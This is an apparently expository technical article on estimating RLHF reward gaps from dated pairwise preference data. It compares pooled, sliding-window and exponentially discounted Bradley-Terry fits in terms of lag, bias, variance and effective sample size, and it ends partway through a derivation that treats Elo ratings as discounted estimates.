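# Lag, bias and variance in pooled and recency-weighted reward estimates

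## Estimating a reward from preference data gathered over time

A reward estimate is a numerical score, fitted to human judgements, for how much people like a response or an item. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such scores to train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The judgements come in over weeks, months or years, and opinions can change in that time, so whoever fits the score has to decide how much weight to give older judgements. A pooled estimate weights all judgements equally. A recency-weighted estimate gives newer ones more weight, either by dropping everything before a cutoff or by shrinking the weight of each judgement as it ages. Old data can pull the estimate towards opinions that people no longer hold, but discarding it leaves fewer judgements to average over, which makes the estimate noisier.

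### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference data consists of comparisons, each a dated judgement that one response is better than another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers usually collect them. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale. Some early projects used eight grades, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but still reduced the answer to a binary signal for training. The preferred response may be incorrect, since the person only judges it against the other response.

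Paid annotators deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and Lambert gives six weeks as a typical contract length. Opinion probably changes little in six weeks, but many applications also collect preferences from their users during everyday use, and these records can span years. Lambert wants fresh data for a separate reason. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the current family of models, so the responses can become outdated even if opinions don't change.

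To turn comparisons into rewards, developers normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had studied much the same model in the 1920s). Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

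The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, $\Delta$. It equals the log-odds of A winning, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A gap of 0 means an even split, 0.5 means 62% of people prefer A, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change them.

Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable (maximum likelihood). With one question and two responses, if 60 out of 100 people chose A, the fitted gap is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. For a language model, the reward is typically a small neural network on top of the model's last layer, and the developer adjusts its parameters to maximise the sum of $\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ over all comparisons, where each gap is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward network and computes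 an implicit reward from the language model's probabilities, but it maximises the same kind of sum, so the question of how to weight the comparisons arises there too.

That sum doesn't depend on when the comparisons were made, so shuffling three years of them would give the same fit. This is appropriate only if each gap stayed the same for all three years. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, call this condition the stationarity assumption and list ways it can fail: new information comes out, social influences and cultural trends shift, or the make-up of the audience changes. In the last case, the average can move without any individual changing their mind. A fit that ignores dates treats such a change as noise in the labels.

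LMSYS faced this choice when running Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between the responses of two language models. Its blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the move from online Elo ratings to a Bradley-Terry model. Elo, a method from chess, adjusts both ratings after every vote, so a vote's influence fades as later ones arrive. A plain Bradley-Terry fit weighs all votes equally. This seems sensible for ranking fixed models, and the site listed dated versions of a model as separate entries. But the voters and their prompts can change over time.

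### One likelihood, three sets of weights

Recency weighting needs only a small change to the sum. Let each comparison $i$ have an age $a_i$, the number of time steps between its date and the newest date in the record, so that the newest comparisons have age 0. Write $y_i$ for the response that won and $y_i'$ for the one that lost. The weighted log-likelihood is

$$\ell_w(r) = \sum_i w(a_i)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_i')\big).$$

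The function $w$ says how much a comparison of a given age counts. The reward $r$ carries no date, because there is one reward function and the aim is for it to describe the present. Old comparisons enter the sum as if people had made them today, only with less weight, and this is how outdated opinion gets into the estimate. The three estimators differ in $w$ alone:

- pooled: $w(a) = 1$ for every age;
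- sliding window: $w(a) = 1$ if $a < W$, and 0 otherwise, so the fit covers the newest $W$ steps;
- exponential discounting: $w(a) = \gamma^a$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

With daily steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a comparison counts half as much after 69 days and about 2.6% as much after a year. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not move the maximum, so only their relative sizes matter.

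The pooled estimate is a limiting case of both recency-weighted forms. If $W$ equals the length of the record, every comparison falls inside the window and has weight 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\gamma^a$ approaches 1 for every age in a finite record, so all the weights become equal; Son and colleagues note this limit for their discounted loss. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the length of the record. On a record of 1,000 days, $\gamma = 0.9999$ leaves the oldest comparison with 90% of the weight of the newest, which is close to pooling. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the oldest has a weight of about 0.00004 and almost no effect on the fit. At the other extreme, $W = 1$ and $\gamma$ near 0 both keep only the newest step.

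These weighting schemes come from two literatures outside language modeling. The first concerns bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs and tries to maximize total earnings. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied payoffs that change abruptly at unknown times. They took the discounted average of payoffs from Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) and introduced the sliding-window average as a more abrupt variant. Russac, Cappé and Garivier (2020), in *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits*, applied the same two sets of weights to the log-likelihood of a broader class of models, which includes logistic regression and hence the form above. Son and colleagues then applied the discounted version to fine-tuning language models.

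The second literature is sports statistics. Dixon and Coles gave less weight to older football results in 1997, and McHale and Morton used an exponentially weighted likelihood for paired comparisons in 2011, according to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023). *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments* (Cattelan, Varin and Firth, 2013) instead models a team's current ability as a weighted mean of its own past results, with weights that shrink geometrically, while giving every match full weight in the likelihood. The model was fitted to a season of American basketball (1,230 matches) and a season of Italian football.

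Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, estimated the whole curve of abilities over time. For each date, they weighted all matches by how close they were to that date, using a symmetric function called a kernel, and fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted matches. They explain that fitting each date on its own would give erratic estimates, because there may be only one match on a given day. In the middle of a record, their method uses matches from both sides of the date. At the newest date, only past matches are available, so a kernel that falls off exponentially gives the discounted fit above.

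### Bias, variance and the weighted-average approximation

With a single question and two responses, one can see what the weighted fit does to the data. Suppose that on day $t$ a developer asks $n_t$ people and $k_t$ of them choose A, and let $w_t$ be the weight for that day. Setting the derivative of the weighted log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\sum_t w_t\big(k_t - n_t\,\sigma(\hat\Delta)\big) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sum_t w_t k_t}{\sum_t w_t n_t}.$$

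The fitted probability is exactly the weighted share of votes for A, and the fitted gap is the log-odds of that share.

For small gaps there is a further simplification. Near an even split the logistic curve is almost a straight line, $\sigma(\Delta) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\Delta}{4}$. Each day's votes then give a noisy reading of that day's gap, $d_t = 4\,(k_t/n_t - \tfrac12)$, and the fit becomes a weighted average of the readings:

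$$\hat\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_t w_t n_t d_t}{\sum_t w_t n_t}.$$

A single vote is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, or 1/4 at an even split. Converting to log-odds multiplies this variance by $4^2 = 16$, so an estimate from one comparison has a variance of about 4, and an estimate from $n$ equally weighted comparisons has a variance of about $4/n$. Unequal weights reduce $n$ to a smaller effective sample size. The Fisher information, the standard measure of how much information data provide about a parameter, gives the same result. The proofs in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) give it, up to a scale factor, as the number of comparisons between a pair times $p(1-p)$, and its inverse for one comparison at an even split is 4.

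The formulas for lag, variance and window length that follow all rely on this approximation, which works well for contested questions but poorly for lopsided ones. At a gap of 1, the straight line predicts that 75% of people prefer A, when the true figure is 73%, and the variance per comparison is 5.1. At a gap of 2, it predicts 100% when the true figure is 88%, and the variance rises to 9.5.

Suppose a developer asks ten new people the same question each day for 100 days. Response A is a cautious answer with caveats and B is a blunt one. On the first day the true gap is 0.005, so people are split almost evenly. The gap grows by 0.005 a day until it reaches 0.5 on the last day, when 62% of people prefer A. The developer wants to know the gap on the last day.

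Imagine running the whole exercise many times with different people. The bias of an estimator is its average result over these runs minus the true gap on the last day. Its variance is the average squared distance of single results from their own average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true gap, and it equals the square of the bias plus the variance. Under the approximation the average result is the average of the true gaps on the days in the fit, which makes the arithmetic easy:

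| Data in the fit | Average estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 days (pooled) | 0.2525 | −0.2475 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| last 20 days | 0.4525 | −0.0475 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| last day only | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The pooled estimate varies little from run to run, but it is only about half the true gap. The mean age of its data, 49.5 days, accounts for the whole shortfall. The estimate from the last day is right on average but nearly useless in any one run, because ten people would split evenly or favour B almost a third of the time. With 100 people a day, the error of the last-day estimate falls to 0.04, but the pooled error falls only to about 0.062, because the bias does not depend on how many people answer.

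This kind of bias arises only when the reward changes within the window. Russac and colleagues use the fact that a window lying wholly after the most recent change point has none. The size of the bias also depends on where in the record the estimate falls. Tian and colleagues bound the error of their kernel method by a variance term, which shrinks as the kernel widens, and a bias term, which grows with the square of the width. This squared growth applies to dates inside the record, where earlier and later data offset each other under a steady trend. An estimate of the present has no later data to offset the earlier data, so under steady drift its bias grows in proportion to the length of the window.

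Very short windows have another problem, which the straight-line approximation hides. The fit may have no finite answer. On a little under 1% of days like the last one, all ten people would choose A, and the log-odds of 10 to 0 are infinite. Bong and colleagues state the general condition for a finite fit, which is that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Borrowing comparisons from neighbouring dates makes this condition much easier to satisfy. Russac and colleagues instead subtract a penalty on large parameters from the log-likelihood, which keeps the estimate finite even when the votes are unanimous. The penalty also pulls every estimate towards zero, most strongly when there are few comparisons, so a short window can give a biased estimate even if opinion has not changed.

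## The date that each estimate describes

In the example of the cautious and the blunt answer, pooling 100 days of votes gave an average estimate of 0.2525. The true gap had that value between days 50 and 51, halfway through the record. So the pooled estimate was right, on average, for opinion about seven weeks before the day the developer cared about. If opinion moves at a constant rate, other weighted averages also match the true gap at one past date, on average, and the weights determine which date that is.

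### Mean age and lag

The mean age of the data behind an estimate is the weighted average of the ages of the comparisons:

$$\bar a = \frac{\sum_i w(a_i)\,a_i}{\sum_i w(a_i)}.$$

Suppose the gap changes by $v$ every step, and write $\Delta_0$ for its value at the newest date. Then the gap was $\Delta_0 - va$ when people made the comparisons that are now $a$ steps old. Under the straight-line approximation, the fitted gap is on average the weighted average of these past gaps:

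$$E[\hat\Delta] \approx \frac{\sum_i w(a_i)\,(\Delta_0 - v a_i)}{\sum_i w(a_i)} = \Delta_0 - v\bar a.$$

The right-hand side is the true gap $\bar a$ steps before the newest date, so the lag equals the mean age and the bias is $-v\bar a$. A University of Texas teaching page on moving averages describes lag as a distance in time and bias as a difference in value.

The estimate is always biased towards past values, so it is too low for a response that is gaining support and too high for one that is losing it. This can hide large differences between responses. Suppose that over 200 days A climbs from 0.4 below some benchmark response to 0.4 above it, while B does the reverse. A pooled fit gives A and B the same reward, although A is now 0.8 ahead, which means that 69% of people prefer it to B. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (Lu, Shi and Tian, 2025) gives an example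 from sport, in which a rising player and a declining player can have similar averages over a season but should not be put in the same class.

If each step brings the same number of comparisons, the mean ages are:

- pooling $T$ steps: $(T-1)/2$, because the ages run evenly from 0 to $T-1$;
- a window of $W$ steps: $(W-1)/2$, for the same reason;
- discounting over a long record: $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

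The last formula comes from dividing $\sum a\gamma^a = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ by $\sum \gamma^a = 1/(1-\gamma)$. On a record of $T$ steps, the mean age is smaller by $T\gamma^T/(1-\gamma^T)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and daily steps, the mean age is 99 days on a long record but only 41 days on a record of 100 days. Pooling the same 100 days gives a mean age of 49.5 days.

The mean age of the data is longer than the half-life, though the two are easy to confuse. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the half-life is 69 days, so about half of the total weight is on data newer than that. The rest is spread over a long tail of older data, which raises the mean age to 99 days. Someone who picks $\gamma$ by its half-life and treats that as the lag will therefore underestimate the lag by about 30%.

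Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, applies the same idea to business forecasts. He calls it "average age" and compares it to the point at which a bar chart of the weights would balance. His formulas are $(m+1)/2$ for a window of $m$ periods and $1/\alpha$ for exponential smoothing, where $\alpha = 1-\gamma$. Both are one step larger than the formulas above because he counts back from the next period, which he wants to forecast. The same adjustment applies to rewards. If a language model reaches its users $k$ steps after the last comparison, the estimate lags their opinion by $\bar a + k$, and $k$ could easily be several months.

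Setting the two formulas equal gives $W = (1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, the window with the same lag as a discount factor of $\gamma$. A factor of 0.8 matches a window of 9 steps, and 0.99 matches one of 199. According to the University of Texas page on exponential smoothing, two matched estimates also have the same bias under a steady trend.

### The pooled lag keeps growing

Each new day makes every existing comparison one day older and adds new comparisons of age zero. With equal daily volumes, the pooled mean age rises by half a day. The date that the pooled estimate describes therefore moves forward by half a day per calendar day. With a window or a discount, the lag stays constant once the record is long enough.

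| Length of record | Pooled lag (days) | Lag with a 199-day window | Lag with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 49.5 | 49.5 | 41 |
| 1 year | 182 | 99 | 89 |
| 3 years | 547 | 99 | 99 |
| 6 years | 1,094.5 | 99 | 99 |

Under steady drift the pooled bias therefore grows by $v/2$ per step without limit, however many comparisons each step brings.

Basketball results give some idea of how much out-of-date estimates hurt prediction, although teams rise and fall rather than drift steadily. Tian and colleagues took ten NBA seasons and predicted the winner of every game in the last three, using only games played before each date. With two fitting methods, pooling all earlier games, which were on average about three and a half to five seasons old, gave the correct winner 59% of the time. The same methods were correct 64% of the time with a kernel one season wide. If the kernel was the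 bell-shaped one from their simulations, the weighted mean age of the games was about 0.8 seasons. Accuracy fell to about 62% with a kernel of one and a half seasons, and to between 62% and 63% with a tenth of a season, where noise is the more likely cause.

### Uneven volume

Developers rarely collect the same number of comparisons every day. If $n_t$ comparisons arrive on day $t$, that day's weight in the average is proportional to $w_t n_t$. The daily volume $n_t$ therefore acts as a second set of weights, which may well be larger than the deliberate weights $w_t$.

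If the number of comparisons collected per step grows exponentially at rate $g$, a day that is $a$ steps old has $e^{-ga}$ times as many comparisons as today, so pooling is the same as discounting with $\gamma = e^{-g}$. As the record gets longer, the mean age of the comparisons approaches $1/g$. If the volume doubles every year, $g$ is 0.69 per year and the long-run lag is about 1.4 years. After three years of collection, the lag is about 1.0 years, compared with 1.5 years at constant volume. A fast-growing service can therefore pool its whole record and still get a fairly recent estimate.

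Deliberate discounting multiplies this effect. If the volume doubles every year, $\gamma = 0.99$ per day gives a lag of 83 days, compared with 99 at constant volume. If the volume halves every year, the lag rises to 122 days. If the volume halves faster than the weights do, for example every 50 days when the weights halve every 69, older days keep more total weight than newer ones, and the lag grows as the record gets longer, as it would under pooling.

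Bursts matter as well, and they are normal where annotators work on short contracts. Suppose a developer has collected ten comparisons a day for two years and then buys 10,000 more in one day. Before the purchase, the mean age was 364 days for pooling, 124.5 for a 250-day window and about 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Afterwards it moves as follows (in days, rounded):

| Days since the burst | Pooled | Last 250 days | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
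|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | 25 | 9 |
| 100 | 243 | 105 | 100 |
| 200 | 327 | 185 | 157 |
| 300 | 409 | 125 | 165 |
| 500 | 563 | 125 | 124 |

All three estimates are very fresh on the day of the burst, but they then age with it, because ten comparisons a day are too few to outweigh 10,000. The mean age of the data in the window is 224 days just before the burst drops out and 124.5 days the next day. With a drift of 0.001 a day, the estimated gap jumps by 0.1 overnight, while opinion has moved by only 0.001. Nau also criticizes windows for dropping old values suddenly. Discounting avoids this jump but takes well over a year to recover from the burst.

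A developer can undo the effect by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons collected that day, so that every day counts equally. The mean age then matches the formulas above again, but the 10,000 extra comparisons hardly reduce the noise.

If all the comparisons for a question have the same date and its gap has its own parameter, discounting multiplies their weights by the same constant. The constant cancels, so the estimate describes that date whatever $\gamma$ is. Discounting can change an estimate only if it draws on comparisons from several dates, whether for the same question or, as in a neural reward model, for other questions that share parameters with it.

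### When the drift is not steady

If the drift rate varies, the estimate is still an average of past gaps, but it may not equal the gap at the mean age. Suppose the gap rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 over one year, then stays at 0.6 for another. A window covering only the second year has a mean age of six months and no bias. Pooling both years gives a mean age of twelve months and an estimate of 0.45, which was the true gap fifteen months ago. If the gap instead jumps overnight from −0.5 to 0.5, pooling equal amounts of data from before and after the jump gives 0, which was never the true gap.

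For a drift rate that changes gradually there is a simple correction. Let the gap $a$ steps ago be $\Delta_0 - va + \tfrac{c}{2}a^2$, so that the drift rate changes by $c$ per step. Then

$$E[\hat\Delta] \approx \Delta(\bar a) + \tfrac{c}{2}\,s^2,$$

where $\Delta(\bar a)$ is the true gap at the mean age and $s^2$ is the weighted variance of the ages. So the spread of the weights starts to matter. A 199-day window and $\gamma = 0.99$ both have a mean age of 99 days, but $s^2$ is 3,300 for the window and 9,900 for the discount. If the drift rate changes by 0.001 every 100 days, the estimate misses the gap at the mean age by about 0.017 with the window and 0.05 with the discount.

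Opinion may also swing back and forth. Suppose the gap follows a smooth yearly cycle between −0.4 and 0.4. A 100-day window reproduces the cycle 49.5 days late and slightly flattened, between about −0.35 and 0.35. Similarly, Nau's forecasts of a wavy series from windows of 3, 5, 9 and 19 periods trailed its turning points by 2, 3, 5 and 10 periods, the average ages in his convention. Mean age therefore remains a good guide to lag when the window is much shorter than the cycle. A 365-day window always gives 0, which matches the true gap twice a year but doesn't show where in the cycle opinion is now.

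### When the gaps are large

The straight-line approximation used so far works when the gaps are small. It is less accurate for lopsided questions because the fit averages votes, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. Suppose half of the data comes from a time when people were evenly split and half from a time when 95% preferred A. The pooled share is 72.5%, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.725/0.275)$, about 0.97. The true gaps at the two times were 0 and 2.94, which average 1.47.

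When all the gaps are on the same side of zero, the fitted gap is closer to zero than the average gap, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. For example, going from 95% to 99% of the votes adds 1.65 to the gap but only four votes in a hundred.

This also shifts the date that the estimate describes. If the gap rises steadily from 0 to 2.94 over 100 weeks, the pooled share is 78% and the fitted gap is 1.28. The true gap had that value about 57 weeks before the end, so the lag is longer than the mean age of 50 weeks. If the gap falls steadily from 2.94 to 0, the fitted gap is again 1.28, but the lag is only 43 weeks. Pooling therefore lags more when a consensus is growing than when it is dissolving. These figures assume that the log-odds move at a constant rate. If the share of votes moves at a constant rate instead, the pooled share and the gap computed from it exactly equal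 their true values at the mean age.

With three or more responses, pooling dates can also make the estimated gap between two responses depend on comparisons with a third. Suppose people compare A, B and C in all three pairings equally often. In the early half of the data they have no preference. In the later half, 95% prefer A to B and 95% prefer B to C, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 99.7% prefer A to C. The pooled shares are then 72.5%, 72.5% and 74.9%. No set of rewards fits these shares, since gaps of 0.97 between neighbours would imply 87% for A over C. The best fit puts each neighbouring gap at about 0.71. Including the comparisons with C therefore lowers the estimated gap between A and B from 0.97 to 0.71, although the votes between A and B are unchanged. The conflict comes only from mixing the dates, since the model fits the preferences in each half exactly.

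### Estimating the present and estimating a past date

Under steady drift, an average of the last 41 days lags the present by 20 days. It is also an unbiased estimate of the gap 20 days ago, because that day is in the middle of the window and the data on either side balance out. Someone who wants to know what people thought last spring can therefore avoid lag by centring the window there. A window can't be centred on the present because there are no later data. An average with non-negative weights has a mean age of zero only if all its weight falls on the newest step.

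Bong and colleagues use a symmetric kernel, which suits past dates. Its bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall off on either side of the date. They split the error at each date into a random part, from the luck of individual results, and a bias, from the difference between win probabilities at that date and at neighbouring dates. They show that the bias is at most a constant times $h$. If a win probability cannot change faster than some maximum rate, then its value for a match at distance $d$ from the date differs by at most that rate times $d$, and the weighted average of these distances is proportional to $h$.

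This is a worst case, in which no errors cancel. Suppose the gap peaks on the target date and falls by 0.005 a day on either side. A centred 41-day window then underestimates it by 0.05, whereas under a steady drift of 0.005 a day the errors on the two sides would cancel and leave no bias. This is why the bias in the method of Tian and colleagues grows with the square of the width. A symmetric kernel averages the steady drift to zero, which leaves a term in $h^2$ times the curvature.

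Their result requires many comparisons of each pair within the bandwidth. With only a few, the data before and after the date don't balance, and the bias is again proportional to $h$. They also assume, as do Lu and colleagues, that the comparisons are spread evenly over time. If the volume grows at rate $g$, a centred window holds more data from after the date than before it. For a bell-shaped kernel with standard deviation $h$, the estimate then describes a date about $gh^2$ too late. If the volume doubles yearly and $h$ is three months, this is 16 days, which is small compared with the lag of a one-sided fit of similar width.

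Bong and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated records of 50 teams over 50 dates, with every pair meeting once per date. Ranks from separate fits for each date were off by 3.75 places on average, compared with 2.29 for the smoothed fits. When the simulated results did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the errors were 10.70 and 5.48 places. Both methods predicted held-out results about equally well, with average errors of 0.37 in the first simulation and 0.49 in the second, presumably because single games are mostly luck. They chose the bandwidth by predicting each match from all the others, including later ones. In one run this gave a bandwidth of 0.03 of the record, or one and a half dates, so the smoothed fits used only a few dates on either side.

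Their real data are five seasons of American football, 2011 to 2015, with 32 teams playing 16 games each. They fitted the whole season but ranked the teams at the last round, where the estimator has only past games to use. This is the one-sided case, so the rankings would lag under a trend. Between six and ten of the top ten teams each year were also in the top ten by Elo ratings, with an average difference of 3.4 to 5.0 places. In 2012 Houston came first in their ranking and tenth by Elo. It had won eleven of its first twelve games and then lost three of its last four, and a lagging estimate would rank such a team too high. But the Elo ratings also use the margin of victory, so lag may not be the whole explanation.

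Fitting a trend can remove the lag from an estimate of the present. The developer fits a gap at the newest date and a slope, instead of one gap for the whole window. For small gaps, this amounts to a weighted average in which the oldest comparisons have negative weight. In a 20-day window, the newest day has a weight of 0.186, the weights reach zero at an age of 13 days, and the oldest day has a weight of −0.086. The weights sum to 1 and the mean age is exactly zero. Proietti and Luati (2008), in *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis*, state that in general, weights with these two properties preserve a straight line.

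Fitting a trend makes the estimate noisier. In the cautious-or-blunt example, the 20-day average had a mean squared error of 0.022. Fitting a trend to the same 20 days removes the bias but raises the variance from 0.020 to 0.074, so the estimate gets worse. Fitting a trend to all 100 days lowers the error to 0.016, the best result so far, but only because the drift in that example is exactly constant throughout.

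Proietti and Luati studied this trade-off for economic series, where analysts want to know the current trend but official statistics come with a delay. Their main example is the number of new houses started each month in the United States, in a series that ended in October 2007, during a steep fall. A centred 21-month fit gives no value for the last ten months. Fitting the same cubic curve to whatever data exist gives values for those months, but the estimate for the newest month then depends almost entirely on that month's figure. In a 13-month version, the centre month has a weight of 0.24 when all the data are available and 0.96 when the six later months are missing. The cubic estimates jumped around with the raw data, suggested turning points that weren't there, and changed a lot once later months came in. With the six later months missing, fitting a straight line instead reduces the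 weight to 0.59, and fitting a constant, which here means a weighted average that favours recent months, reduces it to 0.25. Proietti and Luati recommend accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

Nau's simpler remedy is to add a constant for the trend to the moving average. In his own series, this raised the error slightly, from 98.4 to 99.7. The estimated trend was about 1 unit per period, compared with a typical forecast error of 100. A drift that is small relative to the noise is hard to measure, and correcting for a badly measured drift can add more error than the lag did.

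## Variance and effective sample size

Recency weighting, like fitting a trend, makes an estimate noisier. The amount of noise depends on how many comparisons are averaged and how unequal their weights are. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same variance. For example, a discounted fit to 20,000 comparisons can be as noisy as a plain average of 2,000, in which case its effective sample size is 2,000.

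### The variance of a weighted average

Under the straight-line approximation, each comparison gives a reading of the gap with a variance of about 4, and the fit is a weighted average of these readings. If people vote independently, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, and multiplying a reading by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$. So, writing $w_i$ for $w(a_i)$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{4\sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2} = \frac{4}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

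The effective sample size of a set of weighted comparisons is $n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of comparison $i$. Equal weights give the actual number of comparisons, and unequal weights always give less. For example, two comparisons with weights of 1 and 0.5 have an effective sample size of $1.5^2/1.25 = 1.8$. The formula is usually named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (Nagler, Brock and Palm, 2026) applies it to exponentially smoothed data. At an even split, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

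Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the effective sample size unchanged, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out. Rescaling the weights is therefore a useful check on software, because some regression programs treat weights as counts and use their sum as the sample size. With ten comparisons a day and $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights sum to 1,000, and such a program reports a standard error of 0.063 instead of the correct 0.045. Doubling all the weights would cut the reported error by 29% without any new data.

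The same reasoning works without the straight-line approximation. Chance moves the weighted number of votes for A by an amount with variance $\sum w_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the person in comparison $i$ prefers A. Raising the gap by a small amount $\delta$ raises the expected weighted number of votes by $\delta\sum w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$. The fit adjusts the gap until the expected and actual numbers agree, so

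$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\big)^2}.$$

If $p$ is the same for every comparison, this is $1/\big(p(1-p)\,n_{\text{eff}}\big)$.

Votes are often not independent, because one person's votes tend to lean the same way. If each person casts $b$ votes, and any two votes from the same person have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of $1+(b-1)\rho$. For example, if 50 people cast 20 votes each and the correlation is 0.1, their 1,000 votes have an effective sample size of about 345. This matters most for developers who buy comparisons from a small pool of annotators.

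### Pooling, windows and discounting

With $m$ comparisons per step, the effective sample sizes are:

- pooling $T$ steps: $mT$;
- a window of $W$ steps: $mW$;
- discounting over a long record: $m(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$.

The last effective sample size follows from $\sum\gamma^a = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\sum\gamma^{2a} = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$. Squaring the first sum and dividing by the second gives $(1-\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma)^2 = (1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Nagler and colleagues write this as $(2-\eta)/\eta$, where $\eta = 1-\gamma$. With only $T$ steps, the effective sample size is multiplied by $(1-\gamma^T)/(1+\gamma^T)$.

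The expression $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ is also the length of the window that has the same lag as the discount $\gamma$. So at constant volume, a window and a discount with the same lag also have the same variance. The standard errors below are for ten comparisons a day on an evenly split question, with the same record lengths as in the earlier table of lags.

| Length of record | Pooled | Last 199 days | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
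|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 1 year | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 3 years | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 6 years | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The standard error of the pooled estimate keeps shrinking as data accumulate, while the standard errors of the two recency-weighted estimates soon reach a floor. As Nagler and colleagues note, the effective sample size of a smoothed estimate depends mainly on the smoothing parameter and hardly at all on how much data it has processed. Halving the floor takes four times as many comparisons a day or a window about four times as long. After six years, the pooled estimate is about three times as precise as the other two, but it describes opinion three years earlier.

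If volume varies and $n_t$ comparisons arrive on day $t$, the effective sample size is $(\sum w_t n_t)^2/\sum w_t^2 n_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the one-day purchase of 10,000 comparisons in the earlier example raises it from about 1,990 to about 11,500. If the developer instead reweights the data so that every day counts equally, it rises only to about 2,030.

The formula holds for negative weights too, and it gives the 20-day trend fit an effective sample size of 54 from 200 comparisons.

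### Why lopsided questions say less per vote

A vote carries information about the reward gap between A and B only if the gap affects how people vote. Near an even split, raising the gap by 0.1 changes 2.5 votes in a hundred. When 99% of people prefer A, the same increase changes only about one vote in a thousand. The random scatter in the votes also shrinks as the split becomes more lopsided, but more slowly than the effect of the gap on the votes, so the gap becomes harder to estimate.

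To estimate a reward gap on the log-odds scale with a standard error of 0.1, a developer needs 400 votes at an even split, about 2,100 if 95% prefer A and about 10,100 if 99% do. The standard error of the vote share instead falls as the split becomes more lopsided. With 100 votes, it is 5 percentage points at an even split and 2.2 points at 95%. A lopsided question therefore needs more votes than an even one to estimate the reward gap to a given precision, but fewer to estimate the share of people who prefer A.

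*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) bounds the information in one game between two players by $e^{-|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between them. Games against a third strong player are much more useful for ranking two strong players than games against a much weaker one, which provide almost no information. The same is true of responses, so a developer learns little about which of two good responses is better by comparing each with a bad one.

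### Elo ratings as a discounted estimate

Elo ratings look quite different from a weighted fit, because the algorithm only ever stores the current rating. But the rating is very nearly an exponentially discounted estimate, with age counted in games. After each game, A's rating $R$ changes by

$$R \leftarrow R + K(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R)/400}},$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected score against an opponent rated $R_B$, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Elo points are log-odds in another unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 points.

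Suppose that the opponents' ratings stay fixed, that A's true rating is $R^*$, and that A wins with probability $p$. Close to $R^*$, the expected score is approximately $p + \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,p(1-p)(R-R^*)$. Putting this into the update gives

$$R \leftarrow (1-\lambda)R + \lambda x, \qquad \lambda = K\,\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,p(1-p), \qquad x = R^* + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{S-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

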